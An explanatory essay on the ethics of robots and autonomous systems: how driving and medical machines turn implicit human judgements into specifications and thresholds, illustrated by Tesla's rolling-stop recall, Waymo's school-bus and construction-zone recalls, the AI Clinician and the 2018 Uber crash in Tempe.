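# Technically informed ethics for robots and autonomous systems

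## What technically informed ethics is and how autonomous machines decide

Robots and autonomous systems (RAS) are machines that sense their surroundings, decide what to do and act, with little or no direct human control. Examples include self-driving cars, office delivery robots and insulin pumps that set their own dose. Technically informed ethics is moral thinking about such machines that starts from how they work and aims to find remedies that engineers can build and assure and regulators can use. The term comes from a 2019 British white paper.

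A driver overtaking a cyclist has to choose how much room to leave. A wide gap protects the cyclist, but it takes the car nearer to oncoming traffic or means waiting for a clear stretch of road. A narrow gap saves time but endangers the cyclist, who is unprotected and has no say in the choice. The driver is therefore weighing one person's safety against other people's safety and convenience. That is a moral decision by any ordinary standard, yet hardly any driver experiences it as one. Drivers steer to a distance that feels right, and few could say afterwards what the distance was or why they chose it.

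An implicitly ethical decision affects other people's interests, but a person makes it by habit or skill, without framing it as moral. One example is how much room a driver leaves when passing a cyclist. A computer has no such habits, so a self-driving car's software has to determine the gap, either from a number an engineer entered or from a tendency produced by training. Every car running that software then passes cyclists in much the same way.

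### The white paper and its four tests

Two roboticists (Alan Winfield and Tony Pipe), a safety engineer (John McDermid) and two philosophers (Vincent Müller and Zoë Porter) wrote *Ethical Issues for Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (2019) for the UK-RAS Network, which links British universities, companies and public bodies that work on robotics. They think simple robots with well-defined safety mechanisms probably need only normal engineering ethics, such as the duty to put other people's health and safety first. Harder problems begin when machines take over decisions that people used to make, as in driving a car or flying an aircraft. The paper's central claim is that this makes the ethics of robotics and autonomous systems unusual, "perhaps uniquely so", because human decisions with unspoken ethical content can now move into computers.

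An engineer who sets the timing of a traffic light decides how long a slow walker will have to cross the road, years before that walker arrives, so autonomous machines are probably not unique in applying choices made ahead of time. They are new in that they decide case after case in surroundings nobody fully described in advance, where people used to rely on a human to notice when something was different.

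The paper then requires any remedy to be technically meaningful, possible to build, possible to assure, and suitable as a basis for regulation. It lists these four conditions in one sentence without working them through, so it helps to apply them to some proposals about the cyclist.

"Be considerate to cyclists" is not technically meaningful, because no quantity in the car's software corresponds to consideration. "Never frighten a cyclist" has a clearer meaning, but engineers can't build it until a sensor on the car can reliably measure fear. Engineers can at least aim for "never pass within 1.5 metres of any cyclist, in any weather", but it is hard to assure. The UK government's *Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* describes assurance as gathering evidence and structuring it in a logical argument. Here the argument would have to show that the car detects practically every cyclist in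 rain, glare and darkness. "Keep whatever distance the manufacturer thinks comfortable" might be meaningful, feasible and possible to assure, but it gives a regulator no standard to enforce.

Assurance looks like the hardest of the four. The white paper already identified aspects of RAS behaviour that no existing method could adequately assess. More than six years later, *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) still described gaps to close before autonomous AI-based systems match the integrity of conventional safety-critical systems.

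A remedy can also pass all four tests and be wrong. A minimum gap of twenty centimetres is meaningful, buildable, checkable and enforceable, but it would be a terrible rule. The tests establish only whether engineers and regulators can use a proposal. To judge whether it is good, the paper uses ordinary moral principles. One is distributive justice, which it extends from the sharing of goods to the sharing of risk, where the split must be rational and defensible. Another is reflective equilibrium, which means revising general principles and judgements about particular cases against each other until they fit. In theory a design review is the place to do this, but a footnote acknowledges that, in at least one author's experience, design reviews rarely leave the time or space for it.

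### Developers, operators and the machine itself

The UK-RAS Network paper separates three viewpoints. The first is that of developers, who choose what the machine can do and what evidence is good enough to release it. The second is that of operators, who choose where to use it and whom to put in charge of it. A shipping company that moves its captains ashore to watch several vessels at once has made an ethical decision, even if it did no work on the software. The third treats the machine as a possible moral agent to which people could delegate responsibility. The paper leaves open whether such delegation is ever appropriate and raises the concern that it could let developers and operators avoid responsibility.

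Asaro's *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?* divides the subject differently, into the ethical systems built into robots, the ethics of the people who design and use robots, and the ethics of how people treat robots. The white paper considers designers and users separately and has little on the treatment of robots. Separating designers from users is useful for delegated decisions because developers and operators control different things. Both are usually organisations, whereas much of the ethical guidance available in 2019 was either general or addressed to individual engineers.

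### Sense, understand, decide, act

To find where a machine makes a moral choice, one needs to know its working parts. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) uses a cycle of four steps: sense, understand, decide, act. Sensing produces raw measurements, such as air pressure from a barometer. Understanding turns these into more abstract information, such as altitude, which is calculated with corrections for temperature and weather. The measurements and the conclusions drawn from them form the world model, the machine's working picture of its situation. Deciding means selecting a course of action, and acting means carrying it out.

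An example from *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) shows the whole cycle. A car at a British roundabout needs to turn right, and a cyclist is already on the roundabout, to the car's right. The figures here are only for illustration.

1. Sense. Cameras record pixels, and a laser scanner records distances to nearby surfaces. Nothing in this data is labelled "cyclist".
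2. Understand. Software groups the data into an object, classifies it as a cyclist eight metres away, and predicts that it will cross the car's path in about two seconds.
3. Decide. The car has two options, to enter the roundabout or to stop and wait, and the software selects waiting.
4. Act. The brakes come on and the car stops. The driver behind slows down as well, so the scene has changed by the time the sensors read it again.

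Things go wrong in more than one way. Hawkins and colleagues look for hazards by comparing what is really there with what the machine's world model contains (they call the latter its belief state), and then running through the available options. For the roundabout, four of the combinations are these:

| Is a cyclist there? | Is a cyclist in the world model? | What the car does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
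| Yes | Yes | Waits | The cyclist passes |
| Yes | Yes | Enters | Collision, possibly fatal for the cyclist |
| Yes | No | Enters | Collision, possibly fatal for the cyclist |
| No | Yes | Waits | Needless stop, and a car behind may run into it |

The cyclist suffers the same collision whether the software missed the bicycle or detected it and the car entered anyway. Hawkins and colleagues therefore define the hazard as the car entering while a cyclist is there, without reference to the world model. A faulty belief state is only one possible cause. In their view, the decision ultimately determines whether the outcome is safe.

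That makes sense for a safety engineer, who wants the car to stay out of the roundabout regardless of why it might have entered. For ethics it is a little misleading. A car with no cyclist in its world model makes a reasonable decision to enter. The choice that hurt the cyclist came earlier, outside the "decide" step, when someone set how much evidence the software needs before it reports a bicycle. Requiring less evidence means the car misses fewer cyclists but makes more needless stops, which shifts some danger from cyclists to people in cars.

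Inaction also counts as a decision. When an insulin pump detects rising blood sugar, leaving the infusion rate unchanged can harm the patient.

### How much the machine does alone

Some systems only advise, such as software that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It carries out the sensing and understanding, then leaves the decision to a doctor. Other systems act on their own. London's Docklands Light Railway has long operated autonomously, but McDermid and colleagues point out that it does so in a controlled setting, where physical barriers keep people off the tracks and signals manage the trains. Cars on open roads have no such protection, and their goals are vaguer. A person told to drive from York to London fills in many details without being asked. A machine's developers have to supply those details, and what they specify may fall short of what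 people intend. Burton, Habli and Lawton (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, call this problem the semantic gap.

For road vehicles the usual scale comes from the standards body SAE International. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) has six levels:

| Level | SAE's name | The person's job while the feature is on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Drive |
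| 1 | Driver assistance | Drive, with help on either steering or speed |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Take over when the system asks |
| 4 | High driving automation | None, within the conditions the feature is built for |
| 5 | Full driving automation | None, wherever a human driver could cope |

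The largest change comes between levels 2 and 3. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* gives traffic jam assist as an example of level 2. It steers and controls speed in a motorway queue while the driver keeps monitoring the road. From level 3 upwards, the system performs the entire driving task while it is on. In the older SAE wording given in Just Auto's *SAE levels of driving automation*, a level 3 system relies on the driver to step in when it requests help, while a level 4 system must handle the situation even if nobody responds.

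Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* explains that the levels describe features, not whole cars, since a feature may be off or unavailable. Each feature has an operational design domain: the places, conditions and speeds for which engineers designed it, such as dry motorways below a certain speed. Describing the domain takes judgment. Hawkins and colleagues describe an office robot whose domain includes "walls" and "doors". If nobody records that some doors are glass, a laser scanner may fail to detect them. For a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, they advise listing children and adults separately, because a single entry for "people" hides differences that matter for safety.

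McDermid and colleagues note that shared control around levels 2 and 3 may be riskier than level 4 or 5, because a person has to supervise the machine and handover, the passing of control between machine and person, is difficult. They doubt that the levels are much use for safety work and would rather analyse which tasks fall to the human and which to the system. Labels can also mislead. According to the UK-RAS Network authors, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX was in effect autonomous, though Boeing's engineers probably didn't think of it that way.

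### Written rules and learned behaviour

Engineers can write the "understand" and "decide" steps by hand, train a program to do them, or combine the two methods. In a hand-written component, someone states the rule, such as the formula that converts pressure to altitude. In a learned component, engineers adjust a program using many examples of a task until its outputs are good enough, without stating the objective directly. A learned component that maps sensor input to action is called a learned policy.

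Whether a car's minimum gap from cyclists is hand-written or learned affects how an inspector can check it. If it is hand-written, the inspector can open the file, find the figure, such as 1.5 metres, and dispute it. A learned gap may not be written down anywhere, so the inspector would have to measure it by sending the car past many cyclists on different roads and recording the distances. Deep neural networks, the most common kind of learned component, do not store what they have learned in a form that people can read.

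### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

The common question of whether a machine like this is "ethical" is too vague to answer. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, the philosopher James Moor distinguished four things the question could mean.

- An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions do people good or harm, intended or not. Moor's example is a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time.
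- An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations, usually about safety or security, built into its design. The cockpit device that warns pilots when they are near the ground is one.
- An explicit ethical agent represents ethical considerations and uses them to choose its actions. Moor could offer only fiction, such as Isaac Asimov's robots with their three laws. A laboratory robot built by Winfield's team is a real candidate.
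- A full ethical agent makes moral judgements, can often justify them, and has consciousness, intentionality and free will. Moor's example is a normal adult human being, and he names no machine.

Implicitly ethical decisions are easy to confuse with implicit ethical agents. An implicitly ethical decision is one that a person makes without noticing its moral side. An implicit ethical agent is a machine whose designers considered the moral side at least enough to build in a safeguard, such as a car with a fixed minimum gap for cyclists. If the car simply learned its gap from training data and nobody thought about it, the car is only an ethical impact agent in this respect, however sophisticated it is otherwise.

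Researchers disagree about the border between implicit and explicit ethical agents. Winfield argued in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015) that his robot is an explicit agent. It simulates each possible next action, estimates the consequences, and uses safety and ethical rules to choose between them. He conceded that the rules are hard-coded, that the robot can't justify its choices afterwards, and that it is an "ethical zombie". *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency* (Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik, 2018) sets a stricter standard. It classes a machine that receives a table of numbers for the possible outcomes and picks the best total as only an implicit agent, because the machine does no ethical reasoning of its own. Some theory of which actions are ethical must be the best predictor of an explicit agent's behaviour, and nobody can guarantee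 that the agent will always choose one of those actions.

By that standard, Winfield's robot would probably be reclassified as an implicit agent. Moor (2007) had already acknowledged in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* that the difference may sometimes be a matter of degree, which seems right. But the stricter definition matters in practice, because engineers can try to show that an implicit agent never behaves in certain ways, while the most they can show for an explicit agent is that it always takes certain considerations into account. A regulator may reasonably find that harder to accept.

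### Where a moral choice can sit

None of the choices in the cyclist's case requires an explicit ethical agent. The first comes before the car moves, when someone defines its operational design domain and so decides which kinds of people it must handle. For sensing, someone chooses which instruments to fit, which affects whom the car can detect at night. For understanding, they choose how much evidence the car needs to classify something as a cyclist. For deciding, they choose which options the car considers and how it weighs danger to the cyclist against a few seconds' delay. For acting, they choose how hard it brakes when another car is close behind. If a component is learned, engineers make part of the choice through the examples they collect and what they reward. If the design relies on a person to take over, someone has chosen how much warning that person gets.

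## What changes when a human judgement becomes a specification

A specification describes in writing what a system has to do, and engineers build and test the system against it. Nobody has written down most of what people expect of a good driver or doctor. Burton and colleagues trace the resulting semantic gap between intention and specification to three root causes.

A driverless car is hard to specify completely for three reasons. The first is its open environment. A city street has people and vehicles of all sizes and speeds, new kinds of vehicle appear, and pedestrians may behave differently once they get used to driverless cars, so engineers can't list every situation at the design stage. The second is the system's complexity. It combines several kinds of sensor with learned components, so engineers may be unable to predict its decisions even in a situation they have thought of. The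 third is that decisions move from people to the machine. The specification of an ordinary car can leave traffic law and the occasional hard choice to the driver, but engineers have to specify what a driverless car does in every situation, including those where no completely safe option remains.

With machine learning, engineers can train a system on examples of behaviour they can't describe, so they don't have to write down the intended behaviour first. Burton and colleagues argue that engineers still have to show that the learned behaviour matches the intention, which is hard if nobody has written the intention down.

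Engineers mostly narrow the gap between human judgement and specification by limiting what the machine has to do. They restrict a motorway driving feature to certain stretches of road in good weather and prevent it from overtaking, or they keep a driverless taxi inside a carefully mapped part of a city. They can also make the car pull over when a situation is unclear. Each measure makes the system less useful, and engineers still have to amend the specification after release as they learn how the system behaves on real roads.

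### Crossing a solid line

Suppose a van has broken down in a car's lane on a two-way road with a solid centre line, which drivers may not cross. Most drivers would check that nothing was coming, cross the line and go round. Burton and colleagues use a case like this as a realistic example of a judgement that drivers make and engineers don't know how to specify. They find it more useful than the trolley problem, the thought experiment in which someone must choose between killing five people and killing one. Engineers would never write a trolley choice into a specification, since they design cars to drive cautiously enough to avoid such dilemmas, but even a cautious car will come across broken-down vans.

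"Obey the law" fails as a specification because a car that followed it would stop behind the van and stay there. Burton and colleagues point out that other drivers don't expect such strict rule-keeping, so someone may run into the back of the car. The law also includes duties, such as driving with reasonable care, that don't give an engineer a distance or a speed to program.

"Drive like a person" also fails, because people drive differently. A patient driver will wait where an impatient one pulls out on a bend. Even habits that nearly all drivers share may be hard to defend as design choices. In *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems*, Menon and Alexander (2018) discuss an example from the philosopher Patrick Lin, in which a self-driving car between a truck and a small car moves towards the small car. Human drivers typically do this. It makes the self-driving car safer but puts its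 occupants' safety ahead of that of the people in the small car, and Menon and Alexander think the developers would have to justify that.

A better rule might let the car cross the line when its lane is blocked and the oncoming lane is clear for long enough. Engineers then have to define "long enough". Suppose that passing the van means driving 25 metres in the oncoming lane at 5 metres per second, which takes 5 seconds. An oncoming car at 50 km/h covers about 70 metres in that time, so the self-driving car needs to see about 95 metres of empty road. If the oncoming driver is speeding at 70 km/h, it needs about 122 metres. With a view of 110 metres, the car will go if its engineers assumed that everyone keeps to a 50 km/h limit, and wait if they allowed for speeding. Their assumption therefore determines whether the risk falls on people in the oncoming lane or on people in the queue behind.

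The engineers also have to define "blocked" so that it excludes a queue at a red light. The queue is stationary too, but the car should not cross a solid line to pass it.

### Tesla's rolling stops

At an American all-way stop, every driver has to stop completely before entering the junction, but many slow to walking pace and roll through. Tesla once wrote this habit into its software as a "rolling stop" function, which it described to the US road safety regulator in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022).

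The function worked only when seven conditions were met. The driver had to have enabled it in the settings of Full Self-Driving Beta, Tesla's driver-assistance software. The car had to be approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph (9 km/h), with sufficient visibility, and every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. The car also had to detect no relevant moving cars nearby and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists. If any condition failed, the car stopped completely.

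Tesla released the function in October 2020. It met the regulator twice in January 2022 and decided on a recall the day after the second meeting. The recall covered 53,822 cars, and Tesla fixed them with a software update that turned the function off. The company knew of no crashes or injuries connected with the function.

The cars did what Tesla had designed them to do, and the design was arguably more careful than the human habit it copied. Still, there is a good reason to insist on a full stop, which gives some protection to pedestrians the driver has not noticed. A rule that lets the car roll when it detects no pedestrians does not protect anyone it fails to detect. The absence of known crashes is fairly weak evidence of safety, because Tesla first released the function to a limited group of early users and a rare kind of collision might not have shown up yet.

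The recall also shows that writing a habit down changes how people treat it. Police can do little about millions of drivers who occasionally roll through a stop sign, but a company that lists the exact conditions for breaking the rule has made a product decision that a regulator can ask it to defend.

### The AI Clinician

Tesla's engineers could describe the behaviour they wanted, but that can be much harder in medicine, as Burton and colleagues show with the AI Clinician, a system that advises on sepsis treatment in intensive care. About 20% of these patients die within 90 days. After giving antibiotics, doctors mainly use intravenous fluids and drugs called vasopressors to raise dangerously low blood pressure. Traditional practice favours fluids, but there is some evidence that large volumes increase mortality. Vasopressors are powerful, and in the UK at least, patients who receive them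 need a bed in a high-dependency or intensive care unit. The AI Clinician advises only on the balance between the two treatments, and doctors disagree about what that balance should be.

It works in four steps:

1. The system takes 48 variables from the patient's electronic record.
2. It uses them to assign the patient to one of 750 states.
3. For that state, it recommends one of five levels of fluid and one of five levels of vasopressor. Each scale consists of zero and four dose ranges, which makes 25 possible combinations.
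4. It works in windows of four hours, so the next window brings a new assessment.

The developers trained the program on a database of past patients using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions tend to lead to higher scores. The resulting policy generally recommends more vasopressor and less fluid than those patients received.

The mathematical model behind it is a Markov decision process, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action taken. Two patients whose readings fall into the same state therefore get the same advice, even if one has been improving all night and the other has been getting worse.

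A doctor can treat two patients with the same recorded numbers differently, because clinical decisions also draw on the patient's history and a physical examination. The AI Clinician uses only the numbers. Some fluid losses are missing from the electronic record, and Burton and colleagues warn that the system might recommend more fluid for a patient who a clinician can see is already "waterlogged". Doctors also tend to keep a treatment steady for a while, which may be good for the patient. The AI Clinician doesn't have this tendency, and it couldn't have learned it with the methods its developers used.

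The intention was to treat and cure the patient, but the developers could specify only a preference for doses that were likely to move the patient towards higher-scoring states. For Burton and colleagues, the semantic gap is the difference between that intention and what was specified.

Testing doesn't easily reveal how much that difference matters. Following the system's advice for some patients and comparing them with others given standard treatment might be dangerous, and doctors may refuse when they think a recommendation is unwise. By 2019 the developers had instead used old records to estimate how well patients would have done under the system's advice. To make the comparison possible, they modelled the doctors as memoryless too, and treated differences between doctors' decisions for patients in the same state as random. If doctors had given less fluid to patients who looked waterlogged,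 the analysis would have counted that as chance. So the test left out much of the information that the system lacked, and a good result can't show that this information is unimportant.

The system does have strengths. It can respond to subtler changes than a doctor and a nurse could follow, and its developers showed that it relied on factors similar to those experts consider important. Its narrow task probably helps too. A doctor still makes the final decision, but Burton and colleagues worry that busy doctors will come to accept its advice without question.

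### Choosing in advance

A driver who comes up behind a broken-down van has a few seconds to decide what to do, but the engineers who write the rule for an autonomous car may have months. Menon and Alexander argue that this extra time may raise the standard of behaviour the public expects. They draw on Lin's observation that people judge a driver's decision in a collision by the conditions of the moment, and generally don't blame the driver for a wrong choice unless the driver was negligent. Because engineers don't decide under that pressure, the public may expect their car to react acceptably, whatever a human driver would have done.

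This seems right, but the engineer also knows less than the driver, who can see this particular van, the bend in the road and the child on the pavement. Engineers have to choose without knowing any of that, and Burton and colleagues think engineers can't imagine every relevant combination beforehand. It would be unfair to judge them as if they had spent months thinking about one van, but we can reasonably ask which situations they considered, why they chose the general rule, and whether they changed it when reports of problems came in.

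### One choice, thousands of cars

Software also copies a choice across a whole fleet. Suppose that leaving a slightly narrow gap when passing a cyclist adds a one-in-ten-million chance of injury each time. A driver who passes 1,000 cyclists a year would cause one extra injury every 10,000 years, while a fleet that passes 100 million a year would cause ten every year. The total would be the same for 100,000 human drivers who all left that gap, but with a fleet, one team chooses the gap and can work out the total in advance.

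Copying does mean a mistake can appear in many places at once. In late 2025 the robotaxi company Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles because some had driven past stopped school buses, as it reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). American drivers must stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo had also designed its cars to keep out of the way of buses, which is a reasonable aim. After a software release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, some cars that had stopped for a school bus calculated that they might be in its way and drove on while the stop arm was still out.

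Each instruction made sense on its own, but the software ranked them wrongly. Any competent driver knows that "stay stopped for the children" takes priority over "don't hold up the bus", probably without ever having been told. Waymo counted 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions.

### Waymo's closed lanes

A longer series of errors led California to bar Waymo from its freeways in November 2026. On two days in April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and into lanes under construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed these incidents to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone.

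That "and/or" covers two different problems. A car may fail to recognise a construction zone, or it may recognise the zone but wrongly prioritise avoiding another hazard over staying out. Avoiding a hazard in the open lanes mainly protects the car's passengers and the surrounding traffic, while staying out of a closed lane protects road workers. A human driver would rank the two without thinking about it. Waymo had to specify or train the ranking, and its remedy included software to "more appropriately prioritize construction zones over other freeway hazards".

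Waymo had updated all 3,871 affected vehicles by the end of June, but Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that the company's cars were involved in at least eight similar incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November the company changed the software again to keep its cars away from closed lanes, but a few days later three more drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones.

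California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November. Department spokesperson Jonathan Groveman told the broadcaster KQED that Waymo's driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the company's cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the department also considered a Waymo car's apparent attempt to get around a highway patrol traffic break, in which officers hold back traffic.

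Waymo then stopped its freeway rides in every US market where it offered them (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). To return to California's freeways, it must show that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. It also recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, both for entering closed lanes and for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

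Waymo described the incidents as "largely isolated" and said that nobody was hurt in the November closure. Seven cars making the same mistake on one day in May suggests that the incidents were not very isolated. Waymo also points to its overall record, an 82% reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers. That is a large benefit and should count heavily, but an average over all road users could improve while road workers become less safe. Menon and Alexander call this risk transfer and argue that developers have to justify it explicitly even when the total risk falls. Waymo's July filing does not compare the danger its cars pose to road workers with the danger posed by human drivers, so it does not show whether the cars are more dangerous to them.

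### Deciding for people who never agreed

None of those road workers had agreed to Waymo's priorities. Jason Millar, a philosopher and engineer, has examined what it means for designers to decide on other people's behalf. In healthcare, a moral proxy is someone who makes ethical decisions for a patient who can't. Millar's dissertation, *Technological Moral Proxies and the Ethical Limits of Automating Decision-Making*, extends the idea to machines that make ethical decisions for their users.

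*An Ethics Evaluation Tool for Automating Ethical Decision-Making* (Millar, 2016) gives the hypothetical case of Jane, who is dying of pancreatic cancer. Almost ten years earlier, doctors implanted a defibrillator that shocks her heart when it detects a life-threatening rhythm. It has saved her life twice. She now wants it switched off because she fears a painful shock at the moment of death, but the physician in charge refuses on the ground that this would be assisted suicide. Millar argues that a device which overrides Jane's wishes subjects her to the same paternalism that medicine has rejected in doctors.

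Millar accepts some paternalism. A patient who consents to a course of treatment leaves many smaller decisions to the nurse, who need not ask again before each dose. Designers could have similar freedom over details, as long as they don't impose answers to hard moral questions on the user. In a poll that Millar cites, 77% of participants said engineers did not have the moral authority to decide whether a car should kill its passenger or a child in the road. They split almost evenly on whether the user or policymakers should decide.

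The proxy argument works well for Jane, although the person who overrules her is her physician, and a different doctor could switch the device off. It works less well for traffic, because a car's software may act as a proxy for the passenger but can hardly be one for the cyclist it is passing when it is designed to get the passenger somewhere. Giving the passenger more say could even make things worse for the cyclist. Tesla's rolling stop worked only for drivers who had turned it on, so it met a basic standard of user consent, but pedestrians at the junction could not choose whether it was used.

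Millar partly anticipates this by asking designers to consider "moral users", meaning everyone whose moral situation a technology affects. In Jane's case, they include her partner and the paramedics who might treat her. Menon and Alexander address bystanders more directly. They note that people exposed to a machine's risks may not know the principles that govern its behaviour, and suggest that in some fields the product's certification should include an explanation of those principles. The explanation would inform bystanders, but a cyclist who disliked it would still have to share the road with the car.

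### Airbags, triage and vaccines

One might object that none of this is new. Engineers decide in advance how forcefully an airbag inflates, and a force that suits a large adult can injure a child. Hospitals adopt triage protocols that set which patients staff treat first when there are too many to treat at once. Menon and Alexander offer compulsory vaccination as a parallel, which lowers overall mortality but harms a small number of vulnerable people. In each case, someone made the choice calmly and in advance, and it applies to many people, most of whom never agreed to it.

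I think this objection is largely correct.

 Timing, scale and the lack of consent don't set autonomous machines apart, either singly or together.

The more likely change is that a machine makes decisions in an open environment. An airbag responds to a narrow physical trigger, a violent deceleration, which needs little interpretation. A triage protocol covers much messier situations, but a nurse applies it and can call a doctor when a patient doesn't fit. A driverless car faces situations as messy as the nurse's, often with nobody present who would notice that the rule doesn't fit. A human driver who sees cones between two lanes understands that people may be working behind them, even if the cones are in an odd place.

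Even this is a difference of degree. Jane's defibrillator has a trigger almost as narrow as an airbag's, yet it can still deliver a shock that no sensible person would want. Driverless cars sometimes have human help, and Waymo's summer remedy restored some human judgement by making its remote staff better able to assist a car that had entered a construction zone. The white paper calls these ethical problems "perhaps uniquely" unusual, which is therefore too strong for any one feature but defensible for the combination of an open environment and the absence of a human.

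### The advantages of writing it down

Turning a judgement into a specification also has advantages, including more consistency than human habit can provide. A car with a fixed minimum gap leaves a cyclist the same room late at night as in the morning, whereas a human driver may leave less when tired or impatient. How well this protects the cyclist still depends on the size of the gap.

A specification can also be reviewed. Anyone can read Tesla's seven conditions and argue about them, while few drivers could list the conditions under which they roll through a stop sign. Burton and colleagues propose reviewing specifications before release using reflective equilibrium, the method the white paper relies on. Engineers would run simulations to find boundary cases, such as a car that can avoid an obstacle only by exceeding the speed limit. A team with technical, legal and driving knowledge, whose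 members gain nothing personally from the outcome, would judge what the car should do and compare those judgements with their principles and with what is feasible. They could then revise the specification, restrict what the car is allowed to attempt, or knowingly accept a higher risk.

The results would be a set of reference situations that engineers could use to check the car's behaviour. Other researchers go further and write norms as checkable rules with stated exceptions, although some philosophers doubt that anyone can fully codify moral judgement. Burton and colleagues are more modest about their method, which needs firm time limits to keep up with the technology and ideally a regulator to oversee it. It should give manufacturers more control over what they design, and so narrow the responsibility gap, in which nobody had enough control or knowledge to deserve blame for a harm. But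 it can't settle responsibility for what happens after the design stage.

The greatest advantage is probably how quickly a fault can be corrected. Waymo decided on 30 October 2025 to release a fix for the school bus fault, began installing it on 5 November and had updated every affected vehicle by 17 November. No campaign could retrain 3,067 human drivers in under three weeks. The freeway closures show that a fast update can still fail. In June, Waymo took two weeks to send its construction-zone fix to the whole fleet, but by October its cars were driving into closed lanes again.

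## How perception thresholds settle who is protected

It is easy to agree that a car should stop for anyone in the road, but the car can do so only after its software has detected someone there. The detector, a program trained on labelled images, draws a box around each possible pedestrian in a camera image and gives the box a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software then discards every box that scores below a chosen threshold. Unless another sensor detects them, a person in a discarded box will be missing from the car's model of its surroundings.

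Scores can change abruptly between video frames that look the same to a human. Burton and colleagues describe a detector that gives an object an 83% probability of being a pedestrian in one frame. In the next, it gives the object a 26% probability of being a person and a 67% probability of being a road sign. If the software uses only the most likely label, it treats the pedestrian as a road sign and has no basis for predicting that they might step off the kerb. Yet a sensible driver would brake even if the chance of a person being in front of the car were much lower than 26%.

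### How sure a car should be before it brakes

How much less depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Let p be the probability that a person is in the car's path, C_m the harm from failing to brake for a person, and C_f the harm from braking when no one is there. For simplicity, assume braking always saves the person and correct decisions do no harm.

1. If the car drives on, it is wrong with probability p, so the expected cost is p × C_m.
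2. If the car brakes, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_f.
3. Braking is better when p × C_m is greater than (1 − p) × C_f.
4. Rearranging gives the rule: brake when p is greater than C_f / (C_f + C_m).

If missing a person is 99 times as bad as a needless stop, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%. If it is only nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%. A car with either threshold would brake in both frames that Burton and colleagues describe. A car with a 50% threshold would brake only in the first.

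The formula also works backwards, so a threshold of t implies that failing to detect a person is (1 − t) / t times as bad as stopping for nothing. At 50% the two mistakes count as equally bad, and at 75% a needless stop counts as three times as bad as hitting someone. Few engineers would defend either ratio, but anyone who leaves the threshold at a default of 50% has in effect chosen the first.

This reading holds only if the scores are real probabilities, so that, for example, about half the boxes scored 0.5 contain a person. Many detectors don't meet that condition. For those, engineers have to measure how often the car makes each mistake and calculate the implied ratio from those rates. If a single learned policy does all the driving, there may be no explicit threshold.

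A needless stop can injure people, as in the roundabout example, so a ratio of 99 to 1 isn't necessarily too low, even though a death is much worse than 99 sudden stops. In borderline cases, a car with a 1% threshold makes 99 needless stops for each one that protects a pedestrian. If one hard stop in 500 injures a passenger or someone in the car behind, those 99 stops cause about 0.2 injuries. With a threshold of 0.1%, the car makes 999 needless stops for each useful one, causing about two injuries. The lower threshold could still be right, since these injuries may be minor compared with a pedestrian's death.

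A real car also has options between full braking and driving on, such as easing off or waiting for another frame. Waiting often helps because the next frame may settle the question, but a car at 45 mph (72 km/h) covers 20 metres every second it waits.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own driving system, with a human operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the sequence of labels:

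| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the left lane and not moving |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
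| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, collision imminent |

The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time, about 350 feet (107 metres) away. She was walking across the road the whole time, but the software failed to predict her path because it stopped using her earlier positions each time it changed her label. It treated an "other" object as stationary and assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane.

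The software never labelled her a pedestrian. Even that label might not have helped immediately, because the software did not expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a path only from movement it observed while a person's label stayed the same. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the company trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers. It evidently knew that people crossed mid-block and relied on the operators to deal with them.

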